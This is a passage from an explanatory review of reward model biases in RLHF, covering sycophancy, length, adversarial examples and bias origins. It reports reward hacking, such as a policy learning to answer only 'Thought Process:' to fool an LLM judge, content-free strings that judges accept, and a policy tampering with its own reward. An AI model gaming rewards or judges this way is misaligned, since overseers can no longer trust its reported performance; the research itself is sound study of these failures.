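In a second test, Shapira and colleagues checked whether the gap predicts the direction of change. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, then ran best-of-N with a different language model that had no special instructions. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction.

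Some relationship was likely, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. But it could easily have failed to appear, because the sorting used one model's instructed answers and the selection used another model's ordinary ones. The gap apparently carried over from the first model's answers to the second's. Developers could therefore measure the gap once to get a rough idea of which prompts will cause problems.

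There is less evidence on training itself. Shapira and colleagues compared a published model with a version trained further with PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic. They compared only one pair of models and measured sycophancy across all the prompts together, so the result doesn't show whether sycophancy rose on the prompts where the theory predicts a rise and fell on the rest.

### Length

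Length is the best-known example of a trait that grows in training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the lengthening of answers during RLHF mainly to the reward models. Several groups had noticed it earlier but mostly attributed it to PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of long answers to general questions; Stack, with technical questions and votes from the Stack Exchange forums; and RLCD, with conversations whose preference labels came from the prompts given to a language model.

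The covariance result also holds for numerical traits, so g can be the length of an answer. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The theory therefore predicts that training will lengthen answers, and PPO did lengthen them on all three datasets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
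| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored hardly any better after training, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Answers on Stack were already close to the maximum length when training began, so the policy could gain less reward by lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions may let the reward model use features other than length.

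Unlike the double rewrites of Reber and colleagues, these correlations don't separate length from traits that tend to come with it. This makes little difference to the direction of training, since the covariance is positive either way. But the distinction does affect whether the extra length is a problem, and how far it will grow once the policy has exhausted the other benefits of longer answers.

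Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language-model judges compared the resulting policy with the original. The new policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. A preference for length in the judges could explain part of this but not all, because taking the longest of eight answers gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD than the length formula did, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

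So training for length seems to have improved something else. Without the KL penalty, the win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to reach the target length by adding detail. If they are right, training for length also increased a useful trait that is linked to length.

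A larger β should limit the growth in length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12 on WebGPT, the average answer after PPO had 120 tokens instead of 230. But the judges liked these answers less than those from ordinary PPO, and length still accounted for about 85% of the gain in reward. The penalty slowed training as a whole and did little to shift it away from length. On the other two datasets, the answers stayed about as long as with ordinary PPO.

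### Biases that the policy never learns

An attribute that never occurs in the reference policy's answers can't spread, however highly the reward model scores it, because p(1 − p) in the formula is then zero. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts, where they could calculate every frequency exactly. Attributes linked to reward spread over 2,000 updates, except those that no answer had at the start.

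Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the exact optimum can eventually favor even a one-in-a-million trait, as the bottom row of the first table shows. But a training run learns from the answers it samples. In the arithmetic experiment, each run sampled 12,800 answers in total, so a one-in-a-million trait would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing even once. If it never appears, the policy gets no direct reward for it, although its frequency may still drift as training changes related behavior.

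A policy that is nearly certain of its answer is also hard to change. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model almost always states a fact correctly, whatever the user believes, p(1 − p) is close to zero and sycophancy barely increases. This protection weakens when β is small. In the table, an attribute that starts at 0.1% stays below 1% at β = 0.5 but reaches 96% at β = 0.1. A trait that occurs in one of every thousand answers will also appear fairly regularly during training.

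Wang and colleagues note that language models may never learn some of the biases they found in reward models, because the reference policy is too unlikely to write the answers those biases favor. Triple spacing between words is a plausible example. They still think such biases are worth knowing about, since it is hard to predict whether or when one will appear during optimization. The policy's answers change during training, so a trait that was too rare to be reinforced at the start may become common enough later. Developers also partly choose the starting point. If they fine-tune the reference policy on examples that often praise the question, a reward model that favors praise will have more such answers to reward.

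## How does a bias differ from a single adversarial example?

An adversarial example for a reward model is one answer, to one prompt, that scores far higher than it should. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score gibberish above a meaningful answer. One such answer shows that a reward model can go badly wrong, but it doesn't establish a bias, which is an average over many prompts and answers. If an attribute adds 10 points to the reward on one of 512 prompts and nothing on the others, its bias strength is only 0.02.

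A bias can exist without producing any shocking answers. If a reward model adds half a point whenever an answer praises the question, each of those answers may look fine, and the problem appears only in the average across many answers.

An adversarial example is a single bad answer that gets a high score, and a researcher can find one without knowing why it scores well. To test for a bias, the researcher must first describe an attribute in words and then compare many pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues write that the adversarial examples from earlier work "do not easily translate" into descriptions of general biases.

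### Will training reach it?

The most important practical difference is whether a policy will ever learn from the error. *GenARM* (2024), a method for steering a language model as it writes, uses the formula for the best policy in logarithmic form:

log π*(answer) = log π_ref(answer) + reward/β − log Z.

Suppose a string of gibberish has a reward of 10 and every other answer has a reward of 0. The string is ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the reference policy gives each token a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the string's probability is 10⁻³⁰ and its natural logarithm is about −69. At β = 0.5 the reward adds 20, and log Z is practically zero, so the new log-probability is about −49, which is a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²². If a billion people each requested a thousand answers to this prompt every day, the string would appear about once every five million years. At the same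 β, a one-point bonus for praise raises the share of answers containing it from 5% to 28%.

The string's low probability is only part of the explanation, because any one ordinary answer can be just as improbable. A polite 100-token answer in which every token had a 50% chance also has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. But a vast number of answers praise the question, and together they make up 5% of what the reference policy writes. A bias toward praise raises the reward for all of them, rather than for a single string as the error on the gibberish does.

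This protection depends on β. At β = 0.2 the string's probability is only 5 × 10⁻⁹, but below about 0.145 the reward term exceeds 69 and the string gets most of the probability. At β = 0.1 the exact optimal policy produces almost nothing else. The remaining protection is that a real training run would almost certainly never sample the string.

However, a real training run can find the string one token at a time. Suppose each of the ten odd tokens adds one point by itself. Answers with one odd token turn up about once in a thousand samples, so training can make them common and then add the second token in the same way. Each step takes thousands of samples, instead of 10³⁰ for the whole string. Whether training takes these steps depends on the KL penalty. Making a one-in-a-thousand token nearly certain adds a penalty of about 6.9β, which is 3.5 points at β = 0.5 and 0.7 points at β = 0.1. The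 token's one point of reward exceeds the penalty only in the second case. If the reward model scores only the complete string highly, training can't build it up this way at any β.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with a KL penalty weight of 0.01. A larger language model compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward only if it judged the two to match. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all its responses correct. The policy probably had to change little to produce this response, since these words are a normal way to begin an answer and it only had to learn to stop there.

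Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) argue in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that a reward model won't steer a policy toward odd text that the base policy never produces. This is certainly true of best-of-N. For PPO and similar methods, it depends on the KL penalty and on whether intermediate steps toward such text also increase the reward.

### Searching for adversarial examples and retraining on them

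The method of Zhang, Huo and colleagues searches well outside normal language. An attacking language model writes text, a scrambled mapping replaces its tokens with others, and the reward model scores the result. The attacker then trains on that score. Because the mapping turns fluent text into gibberish, the attacker can explore strings that a chatbot would hardly ever write. This is a good way to show that adversarial examples exist among such strings, but it gives little evidence about whether an ordinary policy, which has no such mapping, would find them.

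Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an ordinary chat model as an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If the target's reward R₁ is above the average for the original chat model's answers, the attacker receives R₁ − λR₂, where R₂ is the second model's reward and λ is around 10. Otherwise it receives a penalty. The assumption is that an answer on which two reward models disagree so strongly is probably bad. Scores from a gold reward model supported this for the attacker's answers, with a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and quality. The correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary answers, so disagreement is useful mainly for spotting very strange text.

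Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had people judge about 50 pairs of answers for each. The judges confirmed that the reward model had favored the worse answer in 100% of pairs for one model, 83% for another and 79% for the third. The weaknesses differed between models, but each is easy to describe. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeat the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers with no punctuation.

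For comparison, they trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. People confirmed failures in only 18–24% of the pairs from these policies. In simulations with a gold model, over-optimized policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Training the attacker took about as much computing time as training an ordinary policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce very strange text in a normal amount of computing time if the reward leads to it, but in these runs the ordinary reward mostly led to milder faults.

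To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired adversarial answers with better ones from the chat model, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. However, peak quality in simulations rose only slightly, and the procedure took three times as much computing as standard RLHF. Adding more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar.

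Such retraining may not correct common biases. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses answers that all the reward models overrate. If both models overrate padding, then padding an answer raises R₂ as well as R₁, and the attacker loses about ten points for every point it gains. The attacker will learn to avoid padding, so the retraining data will contain no examples of it.

Pathmanathan and Huang search for examples closer to ordinary text. To find good answers with low scores, they start with a policy that writes preferred kinds of answers. At each step, they consider its five most likely next tokens and choose the one that most reduces the reward, while giving some weight to fluency. To find bad answers with high scores, they do the reverse with a policy trained on flipped preferences. They then add corrected pairs based on 5% of the training data and retrain the reward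 model.

On two safety datasets, the retrained reward models handled padding, repetition and misspellings better on average, but odd capitalization slightly worse. Their accuracy on unmodified answers fell a little, from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second. Training the existing reward model only on the new pairs worked much worse, reducing its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

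Some of the failures Pathmanathan and Huang found are debatable. In one, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the generated answer is a rambling refusal full of garbled words. They count its low score as an error because the refusal is harmless, but many people would rank it low too. They also note that their method finds failures without explaining them, so someone still has to work out which attributes the examples share.

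### Phrases that work on many prompts

A fixed string that raises scores on thousands of prompts is a specific piece of text, like an adversarial example, but its effect is an average across prompts, like a bias. After their failed training run, Zhao and colleagues tested ten such strings on five sets of questions. The strings included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers a question, so a judge should never accept one as correct.

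| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for any string on any question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and each saw the correct answer next to the empty response.

A policy could also easily produce many of these strings. To find them, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) takes likely continuations from the judge's own next-token predictions and looks for ones that flip the verdict from "No" to "Yes". The paper argues that a policy could plausibly write such text during training. This claim is more convincing here than for gibberish, though text that is likely under the judge may be less likely under the policy, which is usually a different model.

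In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token answer, so they didn't need to search for the extremes. They gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each score its whole vocabulary, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The highest- and lowest-scoring tokens were fairly idiosyncratic. One small reward model ranked "LOVE" near the top and also gave a high score to the obscure word "sonder", while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highly and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

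Across all the tokens, more common words tended to score higher in eight of the ten models. This is a possible bias that can't be seen from any single token. It arises partly because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues accounted for this, the effect remained in five models. It remained in only two when the question asked for the "best" thing, but in eight when it asked for the "worst".

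They also searched for longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" ends with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" They say it is unclear how such behavior interacts with the KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues found, while following up a typo in a sample, that triple spacing between words raised the reward on average for most topics that called for conversational text. Triple spacing fits the definition of a bias on those prompts, even if an ordinary policy never learns it, because it is also easy to describe and can be applied to almost any answer. It resembles an adversarial example in that it adds no meaning and few people would think to test it. A policy might reach it more easily than its rarity suggests, because language models tend to continue patterns, so a few triple spaces make the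 next one more likely.

Wang and colleagues also list an attribute at the other extreme: ending an answer to a coding question with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!" This is as specific as any trigger phrase, but chatbots already write it often enough for training to reinforce it.

### When do many examples show one bias?

A collection of adversarial examples can share a trait that has nothing to do with their high scores. If an attack starts from a row of x's and swaps tokens, most of its results will be ungrammatical, whether or not the reward model rewards bad grammar. Testing whether a shared trait raises scores requires adding it to answers that the attack didn't select and measuring the average change in reward. For the reward model that overrated answers without punctuation, this would mean removing the punctuation from ordinary answers and checking whether their rewards rise.

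Training a judge to reject some adversarial examples can also make it reject others, which is another sign that they have a common cause. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and trained a judge to reject those sentences. On one set of general questions, a judge without this extra training accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time, while a judge with it accepted one 0.1% of the time, even though the added examples were all sentences. This suggests that the blank space and the empty opening sentences exploited the same weakness. But the extra examples account for only part of the judge's robustness. Across all the tests, ordinary training on 160,000 judged answers had already reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the extra examples reduced it to 0.1%.

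Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school math fell from 87.6% to zero. On one set of general questions it fell from 51.4% to 4.9%, but on another only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation. The same judge agreed well with people on real responses, so it does not ignore responses in general. The bias may be better described as accepting responses with almost no content, which covers the colon, the blank space and "Solution" without assuming that the judge favors any of them.

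The description can also be too broad, as it would be if a preference for triple spacing were described as a general preference for sloppy typing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, extra spacing raised the reward by 0.91, but typos lowered it by 0.40 on average and repeated words lowered it by 0.76. A developer who trained the reward model to punish typos would be correcting a preference it didn't have, and might leave the preference for extra spaces in place.

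## Where do reward model biases come from?

Everything that goes into a reward model can introduce a bias. Raters may like a trait, or the answers they choose for other reasons may happen to have it. The pretrained model may already be biased toward the trait, or the policy may tend to include it in its best answers. The right fix depends on the cause, because more careful raters would not remove a bias that came from the pretrained model.

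### What raters prefer

If raters like flattery, a reward model that predicts their choices well will reward flattery. Shapira and colleagues work out what raters' choices must look like for this to happen with sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user is mistaken, and pair each answer that agrees with the user with each answer that corrects them. Let P be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer from such a pair. The mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds of that choice,

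B = E[log(P / (1 − P))],

where both answers come from the reference policy.

The expected training loss on a pair is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals P. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two rewards is then log(P / (1 − P)). So if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, B equals the reward gap, and agreement has the higher mean reward exactly when B is positive.

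A majority in favor of agreement is not enough to make B positive. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons against nine correcting answers in ten, but only 1% against the tenth, which is excellent. They win 54% of comparisons overall. The log-odds are 0.41 for a probability of 60% and −4.60 for 1%, so

B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09,

and correction earns the higher mean reward. If agreeing answers won 5% of comparisons with the excellent correction instead of 1%, their overall share would barely change, but B would be about +0.07. The sign of the reward gap can therefore depend on rare, lopsided comparisons, and a dataset with only a few comparisons per prompt measures those poorly.

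Real reward models don't fit perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is still positive if B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities for these pairs. The proof assumes that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, B must exceed 0.56, a level it would reach if raters chose agreement 64% of the time in every pair. In the example with the excellent correction, δ can be no larger than 0.01, which raises the threshold to about 5 and makes the guarantee useless.

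Raters may favor agreement with a mistaken user because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they know the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters may also share the user's mistake. In that case, people who judge answers to their own prompts should favor agreement more than people who judge answers to someone else's. OpenAI's contractors judged answers to other people's prompts, while visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, judge answers to their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having people judge answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic reward models, but they did not test this.

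Covering both sides of each controversy would not remove this bias, because B can be positive for users on both sides. The reward model can therefore learn to reward agreement with the user, whatever the user's opinion.

Working conditions could also affect raters' choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. This raises the overall probability of choosing it by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward difference by 0.12. With β = 0.1, that increase would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3 at the exact optimum.

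A common quality check is whether raters agree with one another. This check would miss a change that affects all the raters in the same way, as might happen when they work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same material. Shared conditions also make the change harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

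Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they don't measure an effect. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. The most direct test would track individual raters' choices as their exposure to distressing material grows, but only companies have those records.

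### What goes along with winning answers

A reward model can also learn a preference that no rater has. If raters choose well-formatted answers because those answers are more accurate, the reward model may learn to reward the formatting, since the data don't record why raters chose an answer.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for such patterns in seven preference datasets without choosing the traits in advance. For each pair of answers, they turned both into lists of numbers that capture their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into recurring components, to find 32 typical differences in each dataset. On average, about four of these applied to each pair. A language model described each difference in words. The researchers then estimated how much each trait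 changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
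| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 |

Some of these traits could plausibly lead to known biases. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, might learn to penalize honest uncertainty, although the trait in the table also includes plain evasion. The datasets also conflict, since raters in HH-RLHF favored refusing harmful requests, while LMArena's visitors tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. Developers commonly mix several datasets, so their reward models may train on conflicting preferences about the same trait.

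These figures are correlations, so answers with headings might win because they are better organized or because stronger models write them. But Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a trait even if it doesn't cause raters' choices. Predictions based only on the traits they found improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a reward model did. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, where correctness may decide most choices, so the results apply to subjective conversations.

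How developers generate answers also affects what a reward model can learn, since raters can express a preference only about traits that differ within a pair. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment.

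Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that a small amount of data can create a bias. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. They removed the examples that contained bold text or lists, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on the modified dataset and measured the bias on 200 counterfactual pairs for each format.

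| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Skew toward bold after adding bold pairs | Skew toward lists after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. However, the setup made the bias unusually easy to learn. The added pairs differed only in formatting, so the reward model could fit them only by rewarding formatting, and the filtering had removed any pairs in which the formatted answer lost. In ordinary data, differences in formatting are mixed with differences in content, so a few hundred pairs would probably have less effect.

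Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the biased reward models. Training on one fixed batch of the policy's answers increased the use of bold text and lists, even though the starting policy already used both often. In a second experiment, with a policy that used less formatting, they compared this method with PPO and with an iterative method that collects and scores new answers in each round. Both increased formatting more than the fixed batch did. After one round with 20,000 pairs, the iterative method produced about as much formatting as the fixed batch did with 60,000. Scoring the policy's latest answers apparently lets it exploit a bias more efficiently, because each round can build on the formatting it learned in the last.

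### What the pretrained model already favors

Zhang and colleagues' reward model favored bold text in 57.5% of pairs, even though its training data contained none. With 200 pairs, this result is barely distinguishable from chance, but such a preference could come from the underlying language model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models inherit preferences in this way. They extended the earlier work on one-token answers by comparing ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using 54 versions of questions about the greatest or worst thing ever. Experts had sorted the 263 words in the study's main list into agency words, which concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words, which concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

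When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. These differences were medium-sized (0.40–0.43 standard deviations). Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both groups, averaging five to none for Gemma-based models and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama-based models.

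The pretrained models showed the same difference before anyone had turned them into reward models. For questions about the greatest thing, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency nouns higher by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. Christian and colleagues also compared the chat versions of the two model families by turning the formula for the best policy around. If training with a reward had changed model 1 into model 2, that reward would have been

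r(answer) = β · log(π₂(answer) / π₁(answer)) + a constant.

This ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied its logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models. They also dropped the constant and β. With Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 combinations they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

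These comparisons don't show how much of the difference remains after training on preferences. To find out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With other data, about 100,000 pairs mostly removed the gap, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text.

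Ranking "freedom" above "love" is not clearly undesirable, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of a bias. But the experiment shows that the same raters' choices can produce different rewards depending on the underlying model, and undesirable preferences could presumably enter the same way. Starting from a pretrained model is standard practice, and developers can download and use the ten reward models. One-word answers are less typical, although earlier searches for high-scoring longer answers found similar patterns. The controlled experiments also used small models and trained only a small set of added parameters. Training all the parameters might remove more of the inherited difference.

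### What the policy puts in its best answers

In many training pipelines, raters compare answers written by the policy that the reward model will later help train. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how the policy can thereby influence its own reward. If its better answers also contain an unwanted trait, raters will choose those answers for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the trait.

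To demonstrate this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, or poor answers that did not. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. In 41% of pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A check with 20 human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%.

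When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of 1,000 counterfactual pairs. The mean reward was 5.84 for answers with the word and 5.23 for those without it, a bias strength of 0.61. PPO then raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%, while best-of-16 raised it to 60%.

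With the same method, best-of-N also made nine other traits more common, including promotion of Nike, sexist claims and statements about the model's self-preservation. Even when the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When quality was about equal, the share did not increase.

Hahm and colleagues tested whether a reward model from elsewhere would prevent this, using four public reward models that had not been trained on the policy's answers. On counterfactual pairs, all four preferred the version without "AI" 70–87% of the time, so the bias strength was negative. Yet the keyword still became more common under best-of-N, because the policy's answers with "AI" were better, which made the reward gap positive. Skywork's reward model gave those answers an average of −6.3, compared with −37.4 for the others.

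To isolate the effect of the biased reward model, Hahm and colleagues used it to train two ordinary models whose answers showed no link between quality and the keyword "AI". The share of answers containing the keyword rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other, measured when answer quality was highest. The biased reward model alone therefore made the keyword more common, but by much less than when the policy's own answers linked the keyword with quality.

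They also tested three kinds of reward model designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is trained to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and RRM adds training pairs in which the losing answer was written for a different prompt.

| Reward model | Counterfactual pairs in which it favored "AI" | Highest share of answers with "AI" during PPO | Highest win rate against the starting policy |
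|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

InfoRM and WARM favored the keyword more often than the ordinary reward model. This makes sense because the keyword did help predict which answer won in the data, and averaging several models doesn't remove a pattern they have all learned. InfoRM and RRM slowed the spread of the keyword during PPO, but the answers also improved less.

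Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy had a similar drawback. By the fifth round, both answers in most pairs mentioned AI, so the keyword distinguished winners from losers less often. The keyword spread more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and the keyword, and say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. Some of their results make it more plausible that they do. The effect didn't require a trigger phrase, and it appeared when pairs favoring the keyword made up only 5% of an otherwise normal dataset, though not at 3%. They also cite Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models trained to prefer truthful answers can show political bias. A natural link would probably involve something less conspicuous than the word "AI", such as heavier formatting in answers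 on subjects the policy knows well.

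## Which biases do current reward models have, and how strong are they?

Length, hedging and agreement with the user still sway the best public reward models. The size of these effects varies widely, and some newer models have the opposite bias to older ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. The oldest, from OpenAssistant in 2023, uses DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are from 2025, three in the Skywork V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

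Most of the tests use questions with known answers. A reward model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher score than the wrong one. Adding a trait to one of the answers then shows whether that trait outweighs correctness.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Picks short right solution over wrong one | Picks long right solution over wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Sides with user's wrong answer |
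|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

RewardBench 2 is a general test of reward models, on which guessing would score about 25%.

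### Long and short math solutions

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters tried each problem 100 times, and they kept one right and one wrong solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then padded the right solution to an average of 477 words. If length made no difference, a reward model would pick the right solution over the wrong one equally often whether or not the right one was padded.

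DeBERTa's accuracy was no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it rose to 84% when the correct solution was padded. Since the model evidently couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, it was rewarding the padding. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI's accuracy fell from 81% to 56% when the correct solution was padded, so on 44% of problems it scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

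A small model that pads its own solution may also add mistakes or muddled explanations, so part of the penalty on the long versions could have been justified. But a muddled solution with the right answer is usually better than one with the wrong answer.

### Hedging

Fein and colleagues compared plain answers ("The answer is 12") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12"). They argue that a reward model that is accurate on a subject should score a plain answer above a hedged one only when the answer is right. Their ranking puts plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers.

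The reward models mostly favored confident answers, whether or not they were right. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On math questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one nearly three quarters of the time. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, perhaps because it was already close to chance.

The four newer reward models scored plain answers above hedged ones even on difficult math questions. On the questions they got wrong, they scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time. The one clear exception to the general pattern was on a set of trivia-style questions, where AllenAI's model scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time.

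A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and recorded which label earned the most reward. Ideally, a reward model would favor high confidence on the questions it gets right and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the favored label and whether the model got the question right was 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.27 for AllenAI's, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen models, and zero for DeBERTa.

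### Siding with a mistaken user

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy using only questions on which the reward model ranked the right answer first when the user expressed no opinion. When they added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

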